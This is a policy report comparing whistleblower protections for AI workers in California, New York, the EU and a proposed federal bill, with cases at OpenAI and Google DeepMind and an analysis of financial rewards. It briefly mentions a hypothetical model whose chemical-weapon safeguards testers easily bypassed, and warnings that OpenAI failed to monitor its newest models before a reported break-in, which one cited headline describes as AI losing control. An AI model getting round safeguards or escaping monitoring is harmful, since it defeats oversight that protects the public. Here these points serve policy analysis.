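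California's AI law protects covered employees who report a danger before it has caused harm, as long as the danger is specific, substantial and large enough. San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) describes the law as protecting most warnings only after someone has been hurt, which seems to be a misreading. The law defines most types of critical safety incident as requiring actual harm, but it uses that definition to determine who is a covered employee and what a company must report to the state.

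### The anonymous channel and the fine

Large frontier developers must provide an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. They must send the person who made the report a monthly update on the investigation, and share reports and responses with their officers and directors at least every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the developer must not share it with that person.

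LawAI thinks that all employees can probably use this process to report violations, though it is unclear whether companies will give everyone access. Employees who report anonymously may also be identifiable. If only 30 people can use the process and four of them saw the test result, a manager can guess who wrote the report, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid him from trying to find out. An employee needs only good faith to use the process, but she needs "reasonable cause", a higher standard, to be protected against retaliation. Someone with an honest hunch could therefore use the process correctly, be identified and have no claim under SB 53 if the company retaliates.

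Covered employees can also call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, notes that existing law requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review. LawAI, however, criticises the external channels for offering no guarantee of confidentiality, and someone who writes to another office may not have the same assurance as a hotline caller.

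Fines for retaliation are small. SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million do not cover retaliation, so LawAI looks to the Labor Code's general fine, which is at most $10,000 per violation. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for a large frontier developer, takes in that much about every ten and a half minutes. The threat of a lawsuit matters more, since a senior researcher could claim several years' pay.

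### Which companies count as large frontier developers

A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later rounds of training. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must give employees the anonymous channel and publish a safety framework.

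On 26 January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI as the only large one. As of December 2026, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) almost certainly all count as large, and Meta very probably does.

The $500 million revenue threshold is easy to apply. Google and Meta have far exceeded it for years, and Anthropic took in billions in 2025. SpaceXAI's total can include the revenue of its owner, SpaceX.

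Computing power is harder to check because companies rarely publish how much they use. The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, which is about a fifth of the threshold. The Assembly committee's analysis cited a projection that some models would use roughly 100 times as much computing in 2026 as in 2023. Every company competing with the best models is therefore probably above the threshold by now. Anthropic has published a framework for complying with SB 53, which removes most of the doubt in its case.

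There is no official list, though, so an employee at a smaller company may not know whether the law applies to her employer.

### New York protects warnings about smaller dangers

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has no whistleblower section. The state relies instead on section 740 of its Labor Law, which covers all industries and has been in roughly its present form since January 2022.

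New York's Section 740 protects an employee who reports a practice of her employer that she reasonably believes is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It also covers former employees and most individual contractors. It sets no minimum number of deaths, and LawAI reads it as covering significant harm to even one person. A New York employee who reported a flaw likely to kill 40 people would therefore have protection that her colleague in San Francisco might lack.

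California lets employees go directly to the authorities, but in New York an employee must first make a good-faith effort to tell her supervisor, unless she has reason to fear serious imminent danger, destruction of evidence or physical harm, or believes that the supervisor already knows and won't act. A person who wins under section 740 can get lost earnings and either her job back or future pay in its place. She can also get punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful, malicious or wanton, and the civil penalty is again no more than $10,000.

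### Europe covers more people but usually requires a breach

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of many EU laws. Since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders, unpaid trainees and people who work for a company's suppliers, if they learned about the breach through their work. It also protects whistleblowers' colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. LawAI regards the lack of protection for relatives as a weakness of SB 53, because in many couples in the San Francisco area both partners work in AI.

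The whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. She can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. If she then suffers harm such as dismissal, a court must presume retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. This is easier for the employee than in California, where she must first show a link between her report and the dismissal.

She can also go public and keep her protection if an authority has failed to act in time, if the public faces an imminent or obvious danger, or if reporting to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing.

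The directive covers breaches of the law rather than dangers, which is a weakness when it is applied to AI. But its definition of a breach includes acts that defeat the purpose of a rule, and the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A developer that ignores a dangerous test result may therefore be breaking the law. Most of the duties for high-risk systems, such as triage software, start only in December 2027 or later, so employees have fewer breaches to report until then.

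The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it to report suspected breaches anonymously in any official EU language and answer the office's questions through a secure inbox. A researcher in California can also send a report, but protection against retaliation comes from member states' laws, which would probably not help her if her American employer dismissed her.

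### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would protect whistleblowers throughout the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business that uses AI, including hospitals.

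These people could report three kinds of problem:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI

They could tell a manager, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. A reasonable belief would be enough.

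Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* but list gaps in it. They work for two organisations that campaign for or advise on AI whistleblower protection, so they probably want broad coverage, but their criticism of the bill's phrase "failure to appropriately respond" is convincing. The whistleblower would have to show both that there was a danger and that the company handled it badly. A company that had set up a committee to study the danger could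 argue that it had responded, so her report was unprotected. The law already protects federal employees who report a substantial and specific danger, without this extra condition, and Congress could copy that older wording.

The bill also covers violations of federal law but not state law. An employee who reported that a developer had broken SB 53 would be protected only if they could also show a federal violation or a badly handled danger. Gitau and colleagues would add violations of state AI laws, which now contain most of the specific duties.

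The bill also leaves a gap in protection for outside evaluators, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the person for work. An evaluator employed by a nonprofit would have protection if the nonprofit punished her, but not if the developer cut off her access. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone to whom a developer gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

The remedy may also be smaller than it looks, because AI companies pay much of their staff's income in shares and courts have not settled whether back pay includes them. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If an engineer on that pay received half of it in shares and her case took two years, double back pay would come to about $2.2 million with the shares counted and $1.1 million without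 them. Gitau and colleagues therefore want the bill to mention equity explicitly. They also propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation, protection for people whose visas depend on their employer, and court orders that protect a whistleblower's position before the case ends.

None of this was law as of December 2026. Seven senators sponsor the bill, but BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, lists no action on it after its referral to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

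### How contracts silence lawful warnings

A confidentiality agreement forbids someone from sharing a company's private information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids them from criticising the company, even if the criticism is true and already public. Courts often refuse to enforce either agreement against a protected disclosure. But an employee who reads "you must never criticise the company" may not know about this exception and may not want to pay a lawyer to find out.

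In May 2024, news reports revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreements also barred them from disclosing that the agreements existed. OpenAI dropped the practice after the publicity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that one researcher had risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign.

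In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They also asked companies to support open criticism and not punish employees who went public after other routes had failed.

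SB 53 grants part of what they asked for. It requires the anonymous internal process and bans contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the authorities, but it does not protect disclosures to the public.

*The Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI in July 2024, alleging that its agreements required staff to get the company's permission before giving information to federal regulators and to give up their right to rewards for reporting. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities law violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

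The SEC's rule applies to the agreement itself, so the SEC can act even if the wording has not stopped any particular employee from reporting. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act lacks such a rule. It would prevent a company from enforcing an agreement against someone who had already made a protected disclosure, but it would do little for an employee who read her contract and decided to stay quiet. The SEC's rule can't fill this gap because it covers only possible violations of securities law. Gitau and colleagues want to add a version of it to the Act.

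The problem arose again in November 2026 at Google DeepMind. Two researchers had resigned the month before over the company's military work, which led colleagues in Britain to check their contracts, according to *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (International Business Times UK, 2026). They found that the contracts barred them from publicly criticising Google for the rest of their lives. Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion about the clause, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026).

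Google told the newspaper that it did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left, and that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that Google has removed the lifelong restriction from new contracts but not from existing ones, and that the researchers want it removed from those too. One of them said that if the clause is unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people".

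British law voids a contract clause as far as it would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can include a report that someone's health or safety is in danger. But a worker who goes to the press must meet stricter conditions than one who goes to her employer or a regulator. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) points out that the law does not automatically protect all public criticism. A researcher who tells a regulator about a dangerous model is probably protected whatever her contract requires, but one who writes an article opposing military contracts may not be.

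SB 53 would not solve this problem even if these researchers worked in California. It bans contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the authorities or the right people inside the company, so a clause that stopped them only from criticising Google in public could be legal. Google's promise not to enforce the clause is also weaker than an amendment, because a later management could change its mind. The company could easily settle the matter by writing to everyone who has signed, releasing them from the restriction and listing the officials they may always report to.

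### Five people and five outcomes

In a hypothetical case, a large frontier developer in California is about to release a model that, in tests, gave accurate instructions for making a chemical weapon. The company has added safeguards. It can legally release the model even though its testers easily bypassed them.

If a safety researcher who tested a model believes that someone could use it to kill hundreds of people, and she tells California's attorney general, SB 53 protects her. She is a covered employee, the danger is large enough and she has evidence. She would lose that protection if she gave her results to a journalist.

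A sales employee sees the same results in a presentation and also tells the attorney general. His job has nothing to do with safety, so he has no protection for reporting the danger. A week later the company publicly states that the model cannot help anyone make chemical weapons. If he has reasonable cause to believe the statement breaks SB 53's ban on false statements, section 1102.5 protects him when he reports it. Employees outside the safety team should therefore look for a violation before they report, preferably with a lawyer's help.

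A contractor whom the developer pays directly to attack its models found the way past the safeguards. She may know more about the danger than anyone else, but neither California law covers contractors. She could argue in court that she is really an employee, which California generally presumes unless the company can show otherwise. She might win, but she would already have lost the contract by then.

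If an outside evaluator at a nonprofit with free access to the model reports a violation, section 1102.5 should protect him from his own employer. But it won't stop the developer from ending the nonprofit's access, which is the retaliation he is more likely to face.

SB 53 would not protect a hospital nurse who complained to the state health department that triage software keeps ranking seriously ill patients too low, because a hospital is not a frontier developer. But a separate California health care law protects staff and patients who report unsafe care, even if nobody has broken a rule. It covers complaints to the hospital, its accreditors and the government, but does not clearly cover an email to the software's developer, the only organisation that could fix the fault everywhere the software is used.

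The table also shows what would happen if each person and company were in New York or the EU, or if Congress passed the federal bill.

| Person | California, danger only | California, violation | New York | EU | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Yes, if catastrophic | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a breach | Yes, if the company responded badly |
| Sales employee | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a breach | Yes, if the company responded badly |
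| Contractor who tests models | No, unless a covered employee in law | No, unless an employee in law | Usually | Yes, for a breach | Yes, if the company responded badly |
| Outside evaluator | No | Only against his own employer | Probably not | Probably, for a breach | Only against his own employer |
| Hospital nurse | Yes, under health care law | Yes | Yes | For breaches of some rules, such as those on medical devices | Yes, if the hospital responded badly |

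The nurse is better protected than most of the people who work with the frontier model, because legislators have had decades to write whistleblower rules for hospitals. Another New York law lets health care workers take some concerns about patient care to the news media. The evaluator has the least protection, because New York's section 740 covers only reports about the practices of a person's own employer, and the developer is not his employer.

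### Should protection be narrow?

California legislators originally planned for SB 53 to protect contractors as well, but removed them in early September 2025, shortly before passing the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had raised concerns about the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. He thought that protecting too many people would greatly increase the number who might use the law unfairly, and that the bill had to strike a balance.

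Developers have secrets worth protecting, which is a better reason to limit who receives a report than to limit who may make one. A rival could save months of work by learning how a company trained its model, and a criminal could use a detailed account of how to get past its safeguards. SB 53 protects reports only to the government and to certain people inside the company. Covered employees' reports to the attorney general are exempt from California's public records law, and officials must consider trade secrets and security before passing them on. A contractor who tests a model already knows its weaknesses, and if the law gives her no safe way to tell the attorney general, she may say nothing or tell a journalist anonymously, which is worse for the company.

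Since 2016, federal law has granted immunity from trade secret liability to anyone who confidentially gives a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not clearly cover reports of a danger that breaks no law, so a legislature that wants such reports should extend it.

Companies' worry about premature alarms is more serious. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told legislators that researchers often disagree about what is risky, and that terms such as "specific and substantial danger" are subjective. They preferred existing laws, which mostly require a violation and so set a clearer standard. A mistaken report can delay a useful product and take up investigators' time. LawAI also sees an advantage in SB 53's narrow scope, since the people whose job is to deal with safety incidents are likely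 to make the best-informed reports.

The trade groups overstated what existing law covers. They cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as protecting reports of dangers to public health, but its main whistleblower section concerns fraud and breaches of securities rules. They also cited a California law about unsafe working conditions, which is of little help when the public is in danger. Legislators have accepted less certain limits on which reports are protected in other industries. The San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, and found that the federal laws protect contractors as well as employees and cover safety hazards that break no law.

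Protecting a report doesn't oblige anyone to act on it, so officials can still dismiss a weak warning. Without protection, employees may never report well-supported concerns. New York's broader rule has applied to every industry for almost five years, so its record could be used to test the worry about false alarms. A count of the cases under that rule, and of how many had no reasonable basis, would be better evidence than either side has offered so far.

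On the present evidence, New York's standard of a substantial and specific danger is a better model than California's 50-person threshold, if it also covers contractors and outside evaluators at AI companies. Legislators could keep the strict list of recipients for technical details that might help an attacker or a rival. Disclosures to the public should meet tighter conditions, like those in the EU, because nobody can withdraw instructions for making a weapon once they are published.

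## What reporting costs insiders and whether rewards help

A whistleblower can lose her job at once and wait years for compensation, even if the law protects her. She bears these losses herself, while strangers get most of the benefit of her report. In finance and government contracting, American law addresses this imbalance by giving whistleblowers a share of the money recovered. These rewards work fairly well there, but they depend on large penalties, which American AI law mostly lacks.

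### Thirty well-known cases

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied what whistleblowers lose by reporting and why they do it. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work.

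| What happened, or why the person reported | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Harm to the whistleblower's career | 43–57% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| A moral motive | At least 87% |
| A grudge | At least 33% |
| A financial motive | 27% |

The range is 57–67% because retaliation was clear in 17 cases and the evidence was unclear in 3 more. The motives overlap, since a person can be angry with her boss and also think he is endangering the public.

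Only four of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them, so we can't use the 27% figure to estimate how many people would respond to a reward. The 87% figure may be too high, because whistleblowers have good reason to present their motives as noble. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several people's accounts of each case.

Beri and Baker acknowledge a more basic problem with the sample, which contains only famous whistleblowers whose reports had some effect. It leaves out engineers whose managers thanked them and fixed the fault, which makes retaliation look more common than it is. It also leaves out people whose employers silenced them before anyone listened. Even if the 30 cases had been chosen at random, the true rate of retaliation could be anywhere from about 40% to over 70%.

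Other studies don't establish how often reporting harms whistleblowers. Most of the named employee whistleblowers in the fraud study by Dyck and colleagues said they had suffered at work. In a study of qui tam lawsuits, Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found that whistleblowers' careers suffered less than earlier research had suggested. Beri and Baker also cite interviews by Kesselheim and colleagues (2010) with 26 drug-industry whistleblowers, half of whom reported stress-related health problems.

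Fear of retaliation discouraged at least 43% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study before they reported, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act. Financial rewards and legal protection do little to reduce that doubt.

### Four disputes at OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing his shares by refusing to sign its non-disparagement agreement. He has said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said he had not known about the clause that put shares at risk and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. Even if that is true, employees who signed could not have known that the company would not carry out the threat.

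Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, lost her job in January 2026. She had opposed an "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* reports that OpenAI says it dismissed her, after a leave of absence, for sexually discriminating against a male employee. She calls the allegation "absolutely false" in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. Outsiders can't rule out retaliation either, because the timing fits both accounts.

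In another case, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives dismissed warnings from two employees before the Hugging Face break-in. The employees wrote that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the opening of the story, which Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, executives wanted to release the models on time, and the employees said that the company added no security measures.

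OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He also said OpenAI needed to improve its safety work faster, according to a Chinese summary of the story, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026). There is no report that OpenAI punished the two employees, but their colleagues have learned that a warning can reach the top of the company without changing anything.

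### The dismissals of October 2026

The best-documented dispute is over the dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which became public on 1 October 2026. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR while it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI has explained the dismissals only in general terms. On 9 October, it said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it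 did not disclose the specific reasons (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

The researchers have been more specific in social media posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni).

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | Researcher's reply |
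|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; she reported an accidental click within minutes |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Senior people knew about his work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material |

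All three also deny leaking to *The Information*, a news site that had reported on a new technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. They say the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree to keep models easy to monitor.

Later reports gave another reason for the firings. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) reports that the company had checked their personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. It also reports that the researchers denied ever sharing confidential information outside the company.

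The public evidence can't show who is right. Disappearing messages don't prove a leak, but they destroy evidence that might have cleared the researchers. A company may reasonably dismiss someone who gives away its designs, even if that person also does valuable safety work. But OpenAI could describe the rule it says the researchers broke without revealing secrets, and it hasn't done so. The researchers ask it to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. That request is reasonable whichever account is true, because employees who don't know what is allowed will probably avoid even some work that is.

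Twenty House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar, wrote to Altman about the dismissals on 29 October. Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked it to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information.

The letter gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer, and the company does not appear to have published a reply. On 31 August it had answered an earlier letter from Casar about the Hugging Face break-in, but it didn't mention the two employees' warnings. Casar called that answer "insufficient" (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Letters like these can attract publicity, but they don't oblige a company to answer or to give anyone their job back.

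### How whistleblowers earn a share

When a whistleblower files a qui tam suit under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud on the federal government, the Department of Justice investigates and decides whether to take over the case. She usually gets 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the department takes over, and 25% to 30% if she wins without its help. A company that loses must pay three times the government's loss, plus penalties and the whistleblower's reasonable legal costs (Hutt and Dolinsky, 2011, *Preventing Government Overpayments to Qui Tam Plaintiffs*).

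The SEC's programme, which Congress created in 2010, starts with a tip instead of a lawsuit. If the tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the whistleblower gets 10% to 30% of the money collected.

| | Qui tam | SEC programme |
|---|---|---|
| What the whistleblower does | Files a lawsuit | Sends a tip |
| Who decides whether the case goes ahead | The Department of Justice, but she can continue alone | The SEC |
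| Reward | 15–30% of the money recovered | 10–30% of the money collected |
| Cost of a failed attempt | Possibly large legal bills | Little, apart from any retaliation |

Qui tam suits can reach even dishonesty about doping in sport. In *Noise Reduction*, Casey and Niblett describe the suit that the cyclist Floyd Landis brought in 2010 against his former teammate Lance Armstrong. The US Postal Service had sponsored their team under contracts stating that nobody was doping. Armstrong settled in 2018 for $5 million, of which Landis received $1.1 million. Similarly, an AI developer that lied about safety tests in a contract with a federal agency might face a qui tam suit. The same lie to a private bank would not support one, because there would be no government money to recover.

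The SEC's programme could also cover some AI cases, for instance if a developer misled its investors about a dangerous model. But few tips earn a reward. Beri and Baker cite SEC figures for fiscal 2024, when the agency received about 24,980 tips and rewarded 47 people. These figures make rewards look rarer than they are, because two people sent more than 14,000 of the tips and most awards relate to tips from earlier years. Still, a whistleblower probably won't receive one.

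### Do rewards produce more and better reports?

The health care result from Dyck and colleagues suggests that rewards lead to more reports. Experiments support this. Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier, which found that financial rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. The experimental results are mixed on whether money also weakens people's moral reasons for reporting.

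The evidence on whether rewards attract sound claims is mixed. Heese and colleagues found that only 30% of the qui tam suits in their sample led to a settlement, which could mean that rewards attract many baseless claims. But suits also fail because the whistleblower lacks documents or gives up when the Department of Justice declines to join. In the version that the *Journal of Accounting Research* published in 2021, the researchers reported that larger financial incentives led to more lawsuits, and that the government joined and settled a higher share of them. That share should have fallen if money had mainly attracted bad claims.

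Two other studies suggest that rewards deter wrongdoing. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compared companies newly exposed to rewards with companies that similar state laws already covered, and estimated that the SEC programme reduced accounting fraud by 12% to 22%. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) examined spending by Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, after large qui tam cases. Settlements of $1.9 billion seem to have prevented nearly $19 billion in further spending.

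Both estimates depend on working out what would have happened otherwise, and Leder-Luis chose large, successful cases. The estimates also concern money, which leaves records that researchers can analyse years later. Nobody has a comparable measure of how often AI developers hide dangerous test results.

In 2014 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority advised against rewarding whistleblowers because they had found no evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. The better American studies came later. In November 2025 Britain's tax authority began offering informants 15% to 30% of the tax it recovers in large cases.

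### Do rewards bypass internal channels?

A company can often fix a problem faster than a regulator can, so it would be a loss if rewards led employees to skip their managers. Heese and colleagues found that whistleblowers had reported internally first in only 50% of the qui tam suits. Hutt and Dolinsky argue that the law undermines companies' internal reporting systems, and they propose limiting the reward to 10% for anyone who doesn't report internally first.

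But the 50% figure doesn't show that rewards are responsible. In Beri and Baker's sample, where hardly anyone could expect a reward, half of the whistleblowers (15 of 30) also made their first report externally. The comparison is rough because the two samples differ in many ways, but it gives no sign that money makes people skip their managers.

Heese and colleagues also found that employees were less likely to report internally at companies with weaker governance. Those companies were less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate, so reporting outside the company was often sensible. Employees elsewhere usually report to their employer first. Of the 22 insiders whom Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed, 18 had tried to get the company to fix the problem before suing. The SEC has reported in several years that roughly 80% of the insiders it rewarded had raised the matter at work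 or knew that a supervisor was aware of it.

Rules can encourage employees to report to their employer first without requiring it. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her report as made on the day she told the company, and it can increase her reward for using the company's system. This works better than the limit Hutt and Dolinsky propose, which would penalise someone whose boss was running the fraud. The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring did raise their concerns internally, so a rule requiring this would have added nothing.

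### The business case against large rewards

Hutt and Dolinsky wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members are often defendants in qui tam suits. They mainly complain that the government pays whistleblowers more than it needs to. One former drug company employee received $96 million in 2010, although she said she had acted out of concern for patients. Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed 26 whistleblowers, and none said the reward had motivated them to sue.

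Hutt and Dolinsky would therefore limit each reward to $15 million. They chose this figure so that a mid-career executive could keep her standard of living even if she never worked again. They calculate that the limit would have saved at least $674 million of the $2.8 billion that whistleblowers had received since 1986, counting only the ten largest cases.

Few people need $96 million to come forward, but a limit of $15 million replaces a lifetime's income only for the whistleblowers who win. To someone with a 10% chance of winning, a $15 million reward is worth $1.5 million when she decides whether to report. Researchers can interview only the people who sued, so interviews can't show how many others stayed silent because the expected reward was too small.

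The critics' second complaint is that large rewards invite weak claims. Most qui tam suits recover nothing. Figures in Casey and Niblett's article show that by September 2009 the government had recovered money in about 26% of suits: 1,076 of the 1,134 it had joined (95%) and 239 of the 3,920 it had not (6%). Officials pick the strongest cases to join, so the gap does not show that joining a case makes it succeed.

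Casey and Niblett argue that a whistleblower often knows better than the government how strong her evidence is, and that a lawsuit makes her act on that knowledge because she has to pay if she loses. Suppose a failed lawsuit costs her $200,000, while a successful one costs her nothing because the company pays her lawyers. The table gives her average gain from acting, for a strong case with a 60% chance of success and a weak one with a 5% chance.

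| | Strong case | Weak case |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit, $1 million reward | $520,000 | −$140,000 |
| Lawsuit, $5 million reward | $2,920,000 | $60,000 |
| Free tip, $1 million reward | $600,000 | $50,000 |

With the $1 million reward, only the person with a strong case sues. A weak case also becomes worth bringing if the reward rises to $5 million, or if it stays at $1 million and reporting is free. This is why Casey and Niblett think that lower rewards can sometimes improve enforcement. They expect the SEC to be swamped with poor information because submitting a tip is free.

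The model assumes that whistleblowers care about money and judge their chances well. In practice, many lawyers take qui tam cases for a share of the reward, so they bear the cost of losing and decide which cases are worth bringing. The model is still a good argument against very generous rewards for people who have nothing to lose, but AI engineers usually have a great deal to lose.

### What a report is worth to an AI engineer

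Suppose an engineer has evidence that her employer lied about a model's safety. By law, she would receive 20% of any penalty. She thinks there is a 10% chance that her report will lead to a $50 million penalty, and a 60% chance that it will cost her $3 million in pay and shares.

- Her expected reward is 20% × $50 million × 10% = $1 million.
- Her expected loss is 60% × $3 million = $1.8 million.

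On average she would be $800,000 worse off. If the reward and the retaliation are independent, there is a 54% chance that she loses the $3 million and gets no reward, and only a 10% chance that she gets any reward. The loss would also come years before the reward. Most people dislike such a gamble more than the average loss suggests, especially if their shares are most of what they own.

Money alone would persuade her only if the penalty were at least $90 million, or if her chance of success were at least 18%. But most whistleblowers are not acting for money alone. Without the reward, she would have to care enough about the danger to accept an average loss of $1.8 million. The reward reduces that loss to $800,000. A reward can therefore lead people whose main motive is moral to report.

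The 60% figure may be too high. It is close to Beri and Baker's rate for retaliation of any kind, but unjust dismissal occurred in only 20% to 30% of their cases. If her chance of losing the $3 million were 25%, her expected loss would fall to $750,000, and she could expect to gain financially by reporting.

Having so much to lose also makes her less likely to bring a weak claim. With only a 5% chance of success, her expected reward would be $500,000, far below her expected loss of $1.8 million. Weak claims are more likely to come from people with no job in the industry to lose. Beri and Baker therefore suggest giving AI whistleblowers more than the usual 10% to 30%, but the reward must stay below the penalty. If a company paid a $10 million penalty and its employee received $12 million, the two could arrange a violation and share the $2 million gain.

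A larger share would achieve little under a law like SB 53, whose penalty is at most $1 million per violation. SB 53 pays no reward, but if it did, a 20% share with a 10% chance of success would be worth $20,000 to her. Even the whole penalty would be worth only $100,000. She would need the state to win the maximum penalty for 90 violations before the reward matched her expected loss.

The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue for developers of general-purpose models. A company with revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, enough to fund substantial rewards, but EU law doesn't give whistleblowers a share.

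### Other ways to reduce the cost

A legislature that can't or won't raise penalties can still make reporting less costly. The table applies invented but plausible effects to the same engineer, whose expected loss is $1.8 million.

| Measure | Assumed effect | Value to the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of a $50 million penalty | 10% chance of success | $1,000,000 |
| 20% of a $1 million penalty | 10% chance of success | $20,000 |
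| Fixed award of $500,000 | 40% chance that officials confirm her report | $200,000 |
| Legal defence fund | Chance of losing $3 million falls from 60% to 45% | $450,000 |
| Protection of equity | She keeps $1.5 million of the $3 million whatever happens | $900,000 |

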